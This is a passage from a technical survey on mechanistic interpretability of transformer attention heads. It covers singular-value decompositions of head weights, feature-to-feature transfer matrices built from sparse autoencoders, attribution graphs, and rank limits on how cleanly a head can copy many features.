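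Singular directions can be good coordinates for list position, but a feature such as "fourth item in the list" corresponds to a region of the space they span rather than to a single component. In a task with longer lists, the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Scaling one inhibition component could make the mover head attend to the first or last object, but not reliably to those between. Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components together (7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10) and found that each list position occupied its own wedge of the three-dimensional space, though the wedges began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to values in the correct answer's wedge raised accuracy with three objects from 64 to 86 per cent.

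They also looked for a low-dimensional channel from a head that attends to the previous token to an induction head, which continues repeated text, and found none. This fits the case against singular directions matching the features that heads move. The signal "avoid the first name" needs one dimension with two ends, but a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of the previous token, which may take many dimensions of similar strength.

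### Masks over components

Merullo and colleagues chose a circuit they already understood. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead trained a procedure to choose components across the whole of GPT-2 small. They first folded the head's bias terms, constants that it adds whatever the input, into its matrix. In column notation, their augmented OV matrix is

[ W_O b_V + b_O/H | W_O W_V ]

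and it acts on the attention-weighted source vector with an extra 1 on top. Here b_V is the value bias, b_O is the layer's output bias and H is the number of heads sharing it. The head writes W_O b_V in full at every destination because the attention weights sum to one. The first column can raise the rank from 64 to 65, since b_O need not lie in the space the head normally writes to. This adds another arbitrary choice. Putting 10 on top of the source vector in place of 1, and dividing the first column by 10, would leave the head's output unchanged but would generally change the singular directions.

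Each component then gets a mask m_k between 0 and 1. A component with mask 1 receives the real input, and one with mask 0 receives the input from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version with a different answer, so masked components still carry realistic values. Training keeps the masked model's next-token probabilities close to the original's, while a penalty on the sum of the masks pushes most of them to zero. Ahmad and colleagues masked the QK, OV and MLP matrices together for three tasks. Besides IOI, they used Greater-Than, where the model completes "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, and a pronoun task with prompts like "So David is a really great friend, isn't".

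| Task | Components kept | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | not reported | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is impressive, but accuracy on IOI drops by nine points. Ahmad and colleagues say the pruning had minimal impact on Greater-Than as well, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33. Many later years are correct answers, so the mismatch may be less serious than it looks, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure.

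The learned selections did better than selections made at random or by largest singular value. This shows that the training found useful components, and it supports the earlier warning that a large singular value does not indicate importance. It does not establish that singular directions are the right units, which would require comparing them with rotated directions within each head, a control the word lists also lacked.

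The pronoun task provides the clearest OV examples. The top component of head 10.9 writes "her" and "she". Its read direction has an average dot product with the head's input of −0.27 on prompts about men and +0.65 on prompts about women. The top component of head 11.7 writes "herself" and "her", and its singular value is more than twice as large. But its averages are +0.76 and +0.77, so it pushes towards feminine words almost equally in both cases. Its word list accurately describes what it writes but is a poor guide to what the head distinguishes. Training gave this component a mask close to zero.

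To test causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each gender component's dot product with its average for the other gender, then multiplied the change by an amplification factor. In the table, the logit gap is the correct pronoun's score minus the opposite pronoun's, and "switched" is the share of original-pronoun predictions that changed to the opposite pronoun.

| Edit | "He" prompts: gap | Switched | "She" prompts: gap | Switched |
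|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.53 | – | +2.84 | – |
| Swap all, no amplification | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| Swap all, ×2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| Swap all, ×5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| Swap own-gender components only, no amplification | +0.60 | 8.9% | +2.05 | 2.8% |

These edits flip pronouns perfectly only when they are amplified. Adding a large enough multiple of a vector that raises "she" will produce "she" whether or not the model uses that vector as a unit, so the unamplified results are the informative ones. At natural strength, swapping works well in one direction and hardly at all in the other, which suggests that these components carry a good part of the gender signal but not all of it. The method also adds the change to the final residual stream, after every layer has run, so it tests only the direct path to the output.

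Ahmad and colleagues also divide head 9.6, another mover head, into separate functions: detecting the first token, separating names from actions, and picking out names. These are components of the QK circuit, so they concern where the head attends and aren't evidence about what it moves.

### Attention scores with few terms

The most developed argument for singular directions also comes from the QK circuit. If u_k and v_k are the singular directions of W_QᵀW_K on the query and key sides, the score between destination i and source j, before scaling and softmax, is

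x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_kᵀ x_i)(v_kᵀ x_j)

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, noticed that when a head in GPT-2 small attends strongly to one token, a few of these 64 terms tend to be large and positive while the rest roughly cancel. They define the noise as the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less, and call the rest the signal. The signal usually has 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. These terms vary with the input, so one cannot pick them once from the weights, which is how Merullo and colleagues picked theirs.

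Franco and Crovella use the signal terms to trace circuits. They measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal's directions at the two positions, and link the heads that contributed most. Repeating this for the earlier heads builds a graph from a single run of the model, without corrupted prompts. The method identifies what an OV circuit wrote by reference to the later head that read it. It does not show whether that vector is also a singular direction of the head that wrote it.

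Their count can be small even in a head with no special directions, because large terms can cancel. For example, if the total score is 2 and the largest term is 2.5, the rule keeps only that term, even if several others are nearly as large but cancel each other. The 2026 work by Franco and colleagues uses a measure without this problem and adds a control.

### When alignment should occur

Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the toy model of superposition. The model had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend when one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value matched the two features.

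Their first theorem explains why. Let x₁ and y₁ be the chosen features, and let Σ_X = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, which records how the query-side features are spread out, with Σ_Y defined likewise for the keys. If the head should respond to this one pair, the best possible QK matrix is

α (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y₁)ᵀ

for some constant α. The inverse tilts each detector away from directions where other features are crowded, which reduces false alarms. When the features are spread evenly, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity, the tilt disappears, and the singular directions are exactly x₁ and y₁.

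Real features are not spread evenly. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment for small deviations from an even spread, but its formula implies that the guarantee no longer holds once the deviation passes about 0.2 on both sides. Franco and colleagues measured deviations between 10 and 55 in GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, so they ran a simulation with a frozen set of features whose deviations fell in that range. The average cosine similarity between features and their best-matching singular directions was above 0.75. They call this good, but a random direction in ten dimensions has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 with the closest of any ten perpendicular directions, so 0.75 is only moderately better than chance.

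The theory has a better answer to the orthogonality objection. In the toy model, features that the head used became perpendicular to all the others, because the model also had to reconstruct its input and overlapping features made that harder. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 20 pairs lined up with singular directions. When the head had fewer dimensions than pairs, the strongest pairs each kept their own component and the weakest pairs shared the last one. Most components still matched one feature, which partly answers the counting objection.

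The toy model doesn't settle the problem of equal singular values. In each experiment with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave the pairs different target scores, such as 24, 21, 18 and 15, and these unequal strengths make the SVD unambiguous.

They also tested a real model, Pythia-160M, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training. They ran one IOI prompt and split the attention of twelve heads into singular terms. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they first subtracted the average score of the other source positions. They measured sparsity as the squared average size of the terms divided by the average of their squares, which falls from 1 when all terms are equally large to 1/64 when only one of 64 is non-zero. The terms became sparser over training, but this trend disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions and kept the singular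 values. Some of the largest terms also came from the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values cannot explain the sparsity.

This control is better than any in the work on word lists. But rotating the singular directions while keeping the singular values produces a different matrix, so the comparison is with a head that was never trained. Decomposing the original matrix in other ways would be a stricter comparison. Some heads also showed much weaker sparsity than others.

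### From where a head looks to what it moves

A head's QK and OV circuits share no weights, so the Pythia measurements don't reveal anything directly about what heads move. Parts of the theory do carry over. Suppose a head attends fully to one source token and should write a vector y whenever feature x₁ is present there, in proportion to its strength. If features occur independently and vary equally, and a bias absorbs their averages, ordinary least squares gives

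W_OV = y (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)ᵀ

The read direction has the same tilt as in the QK theorem. The write direction is y itself, with no tilt, because this calculation takes the desired output as given. In a real model, the desired output depends on what later layers read, which this calculation does not model.

If the head should move several features, the best matrix is a sum of such terms, one per feature. This sum is an SVD only if the tilted read vectors are perpendicular to each other and the written vectors are too. In the toy model, the pressure that separates features comes from reconstruction, not attention, so it could also help make these vectors perpendicular. But the pressure may be weaker on the write side, because a head's output is a vector and later layers can separate overlapping features with a nonlinearity, whereas an attention score is a single number that already sums every feature's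 contribution.

The assumption that strengths are unequal is the least safe one to carry over. An attention head often has to attend more to one match than another, which gives training a reason to make their scores differ. But there is no obvious reason for a head that copies names to copy "Anna" more strongly than "Tom". Its useful singular values could be close together, as in the plane example, and its singular directions would then be arbitrary mixtures. The same problem arises in QK circuits that match any repeated token.

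A direct test on OV circuits would be simpler than the one on attention. Choose a direction y that some later part of the model reads, and split the transfer from source vector x_j into the terms σ_k (yᵀw_k)(r_kᵀx_j). There is no softmax to correct for, and the rotary position encodings that complicate QK circuits in newer models do not touch the OV circuit. For the control, write the SVD as W_OV = UΣVᵀ and insert any rotation R:

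W_OV = (U Σ^½ R)(Rᵀ Σ^½ Vᵀ)

Pairing the columns of the first factor with the rows of the second gives another exact split of the matrix, with one term per head dimension (64, for example). If the singular split needs clearly fewer large terms than the rotated splits, the singular directions are special. The inhibition heads would probably pass this test. A head whose singular values are all equal must fail it, because every rotated split is also a valid SVD.

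## How are connections between dictionary features computed through a head?

Singular value decomposition takes its directions from a head's weights. The alternative is to take them from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations, and to use the head's weights only to compute how strongly each source feature drives each destination feature. The calculation is short, and several groups published versions of it in 2024. It works best on a single text, where relatively few features are active. Connection strengths computed from the weights alone are much harder to interpret.

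### The transfer matrix

The calculation uses the decoder vector d_j of source feature j and the encoder vector e_i of destination feature i, which is one row of the destination dictionary's encoder matrix. Passing the first through the head and taking the dot product with the second gives

T_ij = e_i · W_O W_V d_j

Here i and j index features, not positions. The transfer matrix T has one row per destination feature and one column per source feature. Computing it requires no text. The expanded OV matrix from the first section is a special case in which the source decoders are the token embeddings and the destination encoders are the rows of the unembedding.

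On a particular text, source feature j at position s contributes

A_ts × f_j(x_s) × T_ij

to destination feature i at position t, where A_ts is the attention weight and f_j(x_s) is the source feature's activation. The first two factors change from text to text and the third does not.

In a small example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the head has a width of one, with W_V = (1, 0, 0) and W_O = (0, 0, 2)ᵀ. Three source features have the decoders (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). W_V keeps only the first coordinate, so their values are 1, 0 and 0.6. W_O doubles each value and writes it along the third axis. A destination feature with the encoder (0, 0, 1) picks up all of that output, and one with the encoder (0, 0.6, 0.8) picks up 0.8 of it.

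| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Destination 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose the attention weight is 0.5 and only source feature 3 is active, with an activation of 3. Destination feature 1 then receives 0.5 × 3 × 1.2 = 1.8, and destination feature 2 receives 1.44. The destination encoder also applies a bias and a ReLU. With no other input, destination feature 1 would have an activation of 0.8 if its bias were −1, and 0 if its bias were −2. The contributions and the bias therefore sum to the ReLU's input, which can differ from its output.

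The head cannot detect source feature 2. It also cannot distinguish source feature 3 at an activation of 3 from source feature 1 at 1.8, because both produce a value of 1.8. The value is attributed to feature 3 only because the dictionary marked that feature as active.

In practice, W_V projects each source decoder in GPT-2 small to 64 numbers, and W_Oᵀ does the same to each destination encoder. Each entry of T is then the dot product of two of these short vectors, which avoids multiplying full-width matrices for every pair. Because dictionaries of 24,576 features at each end give about 604 million entries per head, researchers either list the largest ones or consider only the features active on one text.

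### Holding layer normalisation fixed

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which divides the source vector by a standard deviation σ that varies with the text. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) treat σ as a constant in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. This leaves the output for that text unchanged and lets them apply the normalisation to each feature separately. If σ were 2 in the example, the contribution of 1.8 would become 0.9.

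All the features at one source position share the same σ, so it affects comparisons between positions but not the ranking of features within one. A table made from weights alone has no value for σ. In the real model, removing a large feature would usually lower σ and so enlarge everything else at that position. Contributions computed with σ frozen leave out this effect, so they don't predict what would happen without the feature.

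### Tracing a feature on one text

He et al. tried the method on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, using a version with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on each module's output rather than on the residual stream. Separate dictionaries for the stream before and after a layer would have different features, which would make it hard to see what the layer had added.

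One feature in the output of attention layer 2 represented the state of six squares at move 8. Its three largest contributions came from features at moves 6, 7 and 8. Othello-GPT labels pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", and the labels swap every turn. White made moves 6 and 8, so a feature meaning "this piece is mine" at move 6 could keep its meaning at move 8, and it contributed through head 5. Black made move 7, so a feature for three pieces that were "mine" at that move had to contribute to "the opponent's" at move 8, which it did through head 2. A head can therefore connect features that have opposite labels but represent the same fact about the board.

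The three contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation. He and colleagues say that most of the rest came from features with the same or similar meanings, which they attribute to redundancy. Their dictionaries were also far from sparse, with about 1,000 features active in each residual stream, and they chose to present cases with a clean structure. The Othello-GPT example shows that the arithmetic can recover a sensible account of a transfer, but it gives little evidence of how many transfers in a language model are that simple.

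MLPs are another obstacle, because they are not linear and a trace cannot pass straight through them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced them with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its encoder reads an MLP's input and its decoder predicts the MLP's output. To cross a head, they carry the destination feature backwards:

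p = W_OVᵀ e_i

The result p is a new detector that applies at the source position. In the example, the encoder (0, 0, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0), and its dot product with the third source decoder is again 1.2. The dot products of p with all the source decoders make up one row of the transfer matrix. The dot products of p with the token embeddings show which tokens would most activate the destination feature through this head. If an important source is a transcoder feature, its encoder becomes the next vector to carry back, and the process repeats towards the input. Dunefsky and colleagues keep only the largest contributions at each step.

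One test of this was to explain features without looking at the text. A feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fired at token 37 of a hidden prompt. Other features at that token suggested it was a semicolon. Attention heads carried contributions from a feature for years at token 36, one for surnames at token 35, and one for an opening bracket at token 31. The guess was that the feature fired on semicolons inside bracketed academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this. This is a better test than finding an explanation after seeing the examples, because the examples could have contradicted the guess.

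The researchers also compared weights with actual runs on the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Across 100 such prompts, the most variable features in layer 10 received their main contributions through head 9.1 from early features that respond to two-digit numbers. The largest connections through the same head, computed from weights alone, also led back to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers had already used the runs to choose which head and which destination features to examine.

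Ge and colleagues make the linearity explicit by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding attention fixed. Every edge between active features then has a constant weight, and the weight through a head is T_ij times the attention. Their simplest example is a feature in layer 1 of GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a second feature, for the opening bracket, supplied 104.1 per cent of the first feature's activation at "1", 102.6 per cent at "2" and 314.2 per cent at "3". On average, 83.8 per cent of these contributions came through a single head.

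A share of 314 per cent is possible because contributions can be negative. By the time the text reaches "3", one bracket has closed, and a feature for closing brackets contributes negatively through the same head. The contributions other than the 314 per cent must sum to about −214 per cent. These percentages are useful for ranking sources, but they can't be treated as slices of a fixed total.

### Dictionaries for attention outputs

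Attributing a feature to heads is easier when the dictionary is trained on the attention layer's own output. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the heads' attention-weighted averages of value vectors, concatenated before W_O is applied. In GPT-2 small, the concatenated vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, so each encoder vector splits into twelve slices of 64, one per head. A feature's input is then a sum of twelve terms, and each term splits further by source position. Kissane and colleagues call this decomposition direct feature attribution (DFA). For such a dictionary, the transfer matrix entry for head h is the h-th slice of the encoder vector times W_V d_j. W_O does not appear because the dictionary is applied before it.

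The dictionaries for GPT-2 small had between 3 and 21 features active on average, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction avoided 76 to 99 per cent of the increase in loss that deleting the output would cause. This is a lenient scale, because deleting a whole layer's output does a lot of damage. Researchers sampled 30 features per layer and judged about 80 per cent of them interpretable.

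Some features depend on very few source tokens. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Across 10 million tokens, the source token "Which" explained more than half of the variance in the feature's input, and more than 95 per cent when the feature's activation was above 2. Three heads each accounted for more than 10 per cent. The transfer is easy to describe for the whole layer, but a transfer matrix for any one of those heads would show only part of it.

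Heads also often have more than one function. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads where all ten were closely related. One of the others, head 10.2, copies digits and completes web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer. Most transfer matrices therefore probably contain connections for several unrelated purposes.

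The dictionaries also made the account of the position signal that the inhibition heads pass on in the indirect object identification task more precise. The features feeding that signal represent whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues checked this without the dictionaries by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and distances between them but kept the order around "and", the model retained 93 per cent of its preference for the correct name. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained about 43 per cent.

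They then followed these features through inhibition head 8.6 to the attention score of name mover head 9.9. The destination was another head's QK circuit rather than an encoder. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in the scores that this path produced, and all the pairs involving a dictionary error explained about 15 per cent. This is one of the more compact accounts of a transfer in a language model, though it covers only one path in a task with highly uniform prompts.

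### When one position dominates and no feature does

Recursive DFA repeats the attribution through earlier layers. It starts from an attention feature, splits that feature's input by source position, splits the residual stream at that position into features, and splits each of those by the earlier layers that wrote it. If an earlier attention layer contributed, that layer's features become the next starting points. The trace does not continue through MLPs.

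Kissane and colleagues applied the method to the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", where the next word should be "he". They chose the layer 10 attention feature that was most active at the last token and summed over all the heads.

| Source position | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "is" | 0.52 |
| "friend" | 0.31 |
| "Dave" | 0.11 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.27 |
| The other six tokens together | −0.11 |

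The token "is" supplies just over half of the positive total. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the model routes information about Dave through "is" to the end of the sentence.

At the next step, the largest part of the 0.52 from "is" is the dictionary's error, at 0.13. The largest feature contributes 0.07, about an eighth of the total, and the next eight together contribute 0.29. The link to "Dave" goes through the second-largest feature, which contributes 0.06. That feature gets its largest input from the MLP in layer 5, where the trace has to stop, and a smaller one from an attention layer with a feature for "the previous word was Dave". So the route exists, but the figures don't establish that it carries most of the information.

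This case differs from the "WebM" example in the first section, where one feature supplied 35 per cent of the activation. A transfer that is sparse over positions may be spread over many features at the position that matters. Dictionary errors make this worse because they contribute to the sum but have no interpretation. Ge and colleagues remove the errors before searching for a circuit, which makes the circuit readable. But if errors are often as large as they are at "is", the circuit omits much of what the head moved.

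### Reading the weights without a text

Researchers can also examine the transfer matrix directly to try to learn what a head does on every text at once. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind, makes this easy to try on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. For each head in layer 13, decoders from the layer 12 residual-stream dictionary and encoders from the layer 13 dictionary, with about 16,000 features each, give a matrix of roughly 268 million entries. The feature descriptions below come from GPT-4o and are slightly shortened.

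| Head | Source feature | Destination feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constants in mathematical expressions | Mathematical or logical expressions | 0.363 |
| 0 | Constants in mathematical expressions | Social equity and representation | −0.353 |
| 0 | Scientific research and studies | Verb forms for completed actions | 0.291 |
| 0 | The word "little" | Equations and physical variables | 0.633 |
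| 0 | Mathematical notation | Types of hats and roofs | 0.379 |
| 7 | The word "already" | Scientific measurements | 0.973 |
| 7 | Object properties in programming | Healthcare job postings | 0.715 |

The first three rows have plausible explanations. Mathematical constants suggest more mathematics, and the negative weight might separate mathematical equality from social equality. Scientific writing often reports completed work, which could explain the third row. The last four rows make no obvious sense, and they include the largest entry for each of the two heads. If a reader can't interpret the largest weights, a plausible explanation for a smaller one is weak evidence, especially with hundreds of millions of entries to choose from.

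Head 7 has a further pattern. Many of its largest entries come in groups of four, with two sources, two destinations and alternating signs:

| | Object-role modelling and database queries | Vector calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming exceptions and errors | 0.958 | −0.940 |
| Data parsing and storage | −0.954 | 0.940 |

The first three of these four numbers nearly determine the last. If the two rows were exact multiples of each other, as they are in the worked example, the last would be 0.936. These numbers appear as four connections in a list of the top entries, but the head may be moving a single direction that has one source feature at each end.

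The tables may be hard to read for several reasons. Some of the descriptions are poor, and ones about "product descriptions" turn up on unrelated text. The layer-13 dictionary reads the stream after that layer's MLP has acted, so the table covers only the direct path from the head. Some entries may be interference. We also can't tell from the weights whether two features ever occur in positions where the head would connect them.

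### Attention in attribution graphs

An attribution graph represents one run of a model as a network, with active features as nodes and their linear effects on each other as edges. Anthropic's earlier graphs used transcoders and summed the effects of all routes through attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which heads carried each edge. With transcoders, two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. If a model has 12 heads per layer and a route can use one head or skip the layer, five layers allow 13⁵, or about 370,000, combinations, before counting the positions along the way.

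They avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge is then the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that simply stays in the stream. The attention part still adds up the heads within a layer, but no longer includes chains of heads. For a single head it is

A_ts × f_j(x_s) × f_i(x_t) × (d′_i · W_OV d_j)

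where d′_i is the destination feature's decoder. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. It differs from the earlier formula in using the decoder instead of the encoder, and in multiplying by the destination feature's activation. They argue that a transcoder's encoder is part of a model that stands in for the original, whereas a sparse autoencoder's encoder is only a tool for finding activations.

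The choice changes the weights. In the worked example, if destination feature 2 had the decoder (0, 0, 1), its weight from source feature 3 would be 1.2 instead of 0.96. Head loadings measure how far a source moves the residual stream along the destination feature's direction, so they don't add up to the input of that feature's ReLU.

The routes could also be broken up with dictionaries on attention outputs, as Kissane and colleagues used, or with a trained replacement for the attention layers. Kamath and colleagues rejected both because reconstruction errors built up across layers until they dominated the attributions. The drawback of their choice is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

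### What frozen attention leaves out

Even a complete list of head loadings takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to one position rather than another. Kamath and colleagues describe prompts for which this is the main thing to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output "Sally", which was correct but explained very little. For a multiple-choice question whose answer was B, the graph similarly traced the output "B" to the letter B in the question, without showing why the model had attended to that letter instead of A or C.

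The researchers split the attention score into pairs of features, one at each position, much as Kissane and colleagues did for the name mover head. In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded to features for the names of aunts and uncles at the source position. When the researchers scaled down those features only where the QK circuits of selected heads read them, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered common names for aunts instead.

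The clearest case is a yes-or-no question about the colour of a banana. The model answered yes when the colour was yellow and no when it was red. A feature for plausible properties became active with "yellow", and a feature for statements that don't fit became active with "red". Both got strong input from features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and wrote the first feature, and another group attended to it when the colour did not fit and wrote the second. Differences between the two sets of source features did not explain the different outcomes.

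Analysing the OV circuits alone would trace both answers back to "banana". The colour determines the answer by acting on these heads' attention weights, so it need not appear among the features they move. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the colour's role by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one where these heads compute their queries, which changed the answer from yes to no.

Splitting the score does not fully explain the attention weight either, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions, as He and colleagues had already pointed out. A head may attend to "banana" partly because something lowered its score for another word, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such effects by hand.

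## Can a head of low rank have a sparse map between features?

Poor feature descriptions may explain some of the puzzling entries in the Gemma 2 tables, but linear algebra also predicts such entries. A head of width 64 cannot copy thousands of features without also connecting many unrelated ones. How much harm these connections do depends mostly on how many features are active together. Researchers who measured this in a small language model found that they could remove most of the connections with little harm, but tens of millions remained.

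### The cost of copying many features

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a copying head as a map from each feature X to say(X), a feature that makes the model output X. If column i of the transfer matrix stands for X and row i for say(X), an ideal copying head has a diagonal transfer matrix, in which each X contributes only to its own say(X). For n features, this matrix has rank n. But every transfer matrix is a product that includes W_OV, so its rank is at most the head's width, d_h. A head of width 64 can therefore copy at most 64 features in this ideal way.

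How far must a larger table depart from it? The bound below is a derivation made here, not a published result about attention heads, though it starts from a standard inequality. For a square matrix T of rank r,

|trace(T)| ≤ √r ‖T‖_F

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖T‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. (The trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values, and r numbers whose squares sum to ‖T‖_F² can sum to at most √r ‖T‖_F.) If every diagonal entry is 1, the trace is n, so the squared entries sum to at least n²/r. The diagonal supplies only n of this. The rest must come from the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, so their mean square is at least

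(n²/r − n) / (n(n − 1)) = (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

For n = 16,384 and r = 64 this is 0.0156, and its square root is about 0.125. A typical feature therefore drives each wrong output about an eighth as strongly as it drives the right one. Reducing the dictionary to 1,000 features only lowers the square root to 0.121.

A single stray weight of 0.125 would add little noise, but the noise grows when many features are active. Suppose 50 features are equally active at the source. An output whose own feature is among them receives a signal of 1, plus 49 stray contributions. If the signs of these contributions are random, their total is typically √49 × 0.125, or about 0.87, which is nearly as large as the signal.

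This calculation assumes that the head copies every feature at the same strength and attends to a single source position, and that the stray contributions are independent. It describes the input to the destination feature before the bias and the ReLU, averaged over outputs, so some outputs could be much cleaner than others. It does not depend on the choice of dictionaries, because the rank limit holds for any encoders and decoders.

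The bound also limits the size of the stray weights but not their number. If the 16,384 features are divided into 64 groups of 256, and each feature drives only the outputs in its own group, all with weight 1, the table has rank 64, 98.4 per cent of its entries are zero, and it meets the bound exactly. But the head cannot distinguish between features in the same group. If one group consisted of first names, the feature for "Anna" would promote all 256 names equally. *Circuits Updates* treats positive eigenvalues in a head's table as a sign that sets of features promote the matching sets of outputs. The grouped table has 64 eigenvalues equal to 256 and no negative ones, so the head would look like a perfect copying head on that test.

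In any arrangement, at least two of any 65 features must have a non-zero weight between them, since otherwise their part of the table would be an identity matrix of rank 65, which is more than the head's rank. By Turán's theorem, a standard result about graphs, the table must therefore have at least 2.1 million non-zero off-diagonal entries, or 0.8 per cent of the total. So a low-rank head can have a table that is mostly zeros, but it must still confuse many features with one another.

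### What could keep the map usable

The simplest remedy is to have fewer features active at once. Several heads can also share one attention pattern, so that their OV circuits add up and the available rank grows. The table below gives the noise as a fraction of the signal, using the same formula and assumptions.

| Available rank | 10 active | 50 active | 200 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (one head) | 0.37 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
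| 256 (four heads, one pattern) | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 768 (twelve heads, one pattern) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last row is also the limit for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, so even twelve heads working together could not deliver the features more cleanly than that. Whether models do spread one behaviour over several heads is discussed later.

A threshold removes only some of the noise when several source features are active. If the noise follows a bell curve and a destination feature becomes active above half the normal signal, then 50 active source features wrongly activate about 4,700 destination features, and five wrongly activate about 600. The number falls below one only when a single source feature is active.

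A head can do much better by moving a small family of features. Suppose it copies 64 perpendicular features, which don't interfere with each other, and ignores the other 704 dimensions of the stream. Features outside the family still leak in, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.036 with each of the 64. Fifty such features produce noise of about 0.25, which is no worse than the noise in the stream itself. A working head seems more likely to copy a small family like this than a whole dictionary. Its transfer matrix would still be full of small non-zero numbers.

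In principle, a better reading method could remove some of the noise. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) discusses "explaining away", in which the evidence for one feature shrinks when other active features already account for it. A head cannot do this for what it moves because, once attention is fixed, it applies the same linear map whatever else is active. Any correction has to come from later layers.

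The random signs are the weakest assumption. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference behaves like noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated. If features tend to occur together, a model can arrange them so that overlapping features reinforce each other. In the extreme case, where the activations of all the features vary along no more dimensions than the model has, a linear map can reconstruct every feature without error. A head of width 64 could then carry thousands of features perfectly through a completely dense table. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap, which links unrelated concepts, from structural overlap, which reflects real relationships in the data. The rank bound applies to both, so it doesn't show how much of a dense table is noise.

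### Interference weights in toy models

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, under superposition, an observed weight between two features mixes the intended connection with interference. Even perfect dictionaries would not remove this interference, because the features would still have to pass through the same narrow matrices.

Olah and colleagues studied the effect by reinterpreting the toy model of superposition. W compresses the features and Wᵀ expands them again, so the table of feature-to-feature weights is U = WᵀW. The ideal table is the identity. In their simplest version, 100 features share 20 dimensions and each is active 2 per cent of the time. If the model copied all 100 at full strength, its typical stray weight would be at least 0.20, by the bound above. The model can tolerate this because only two features are active on average.

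They offer two definitions of interference. One compares the observed weight with the ideal weight, which a larger model would learn if every feature had its own dimension. Under the other, a weight counts as real if removing it makes the loss worse. The definitions can give different answers, and both take a lot of compute to apply to a large model.

When Olah and colleagues trained the same toy model twice from different random starting points, the real weights were positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Comparing runs is a useful test, but the real weights in this simple model were also larger, so a cut-off on size would have worked nearly as well. They therefore built a harder version, which had to implement a sparse random matrix of connections with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and there the real and interference weights overlapped in size.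 They had already seen this overlap in a language model, in a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

In another variant, the features came in two sets of 100 that never occurred together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense, because a connection between features that never occur together does not affect the model's loss. The largest entries in a transfer matrix may therefore be the ones that training constrained least.

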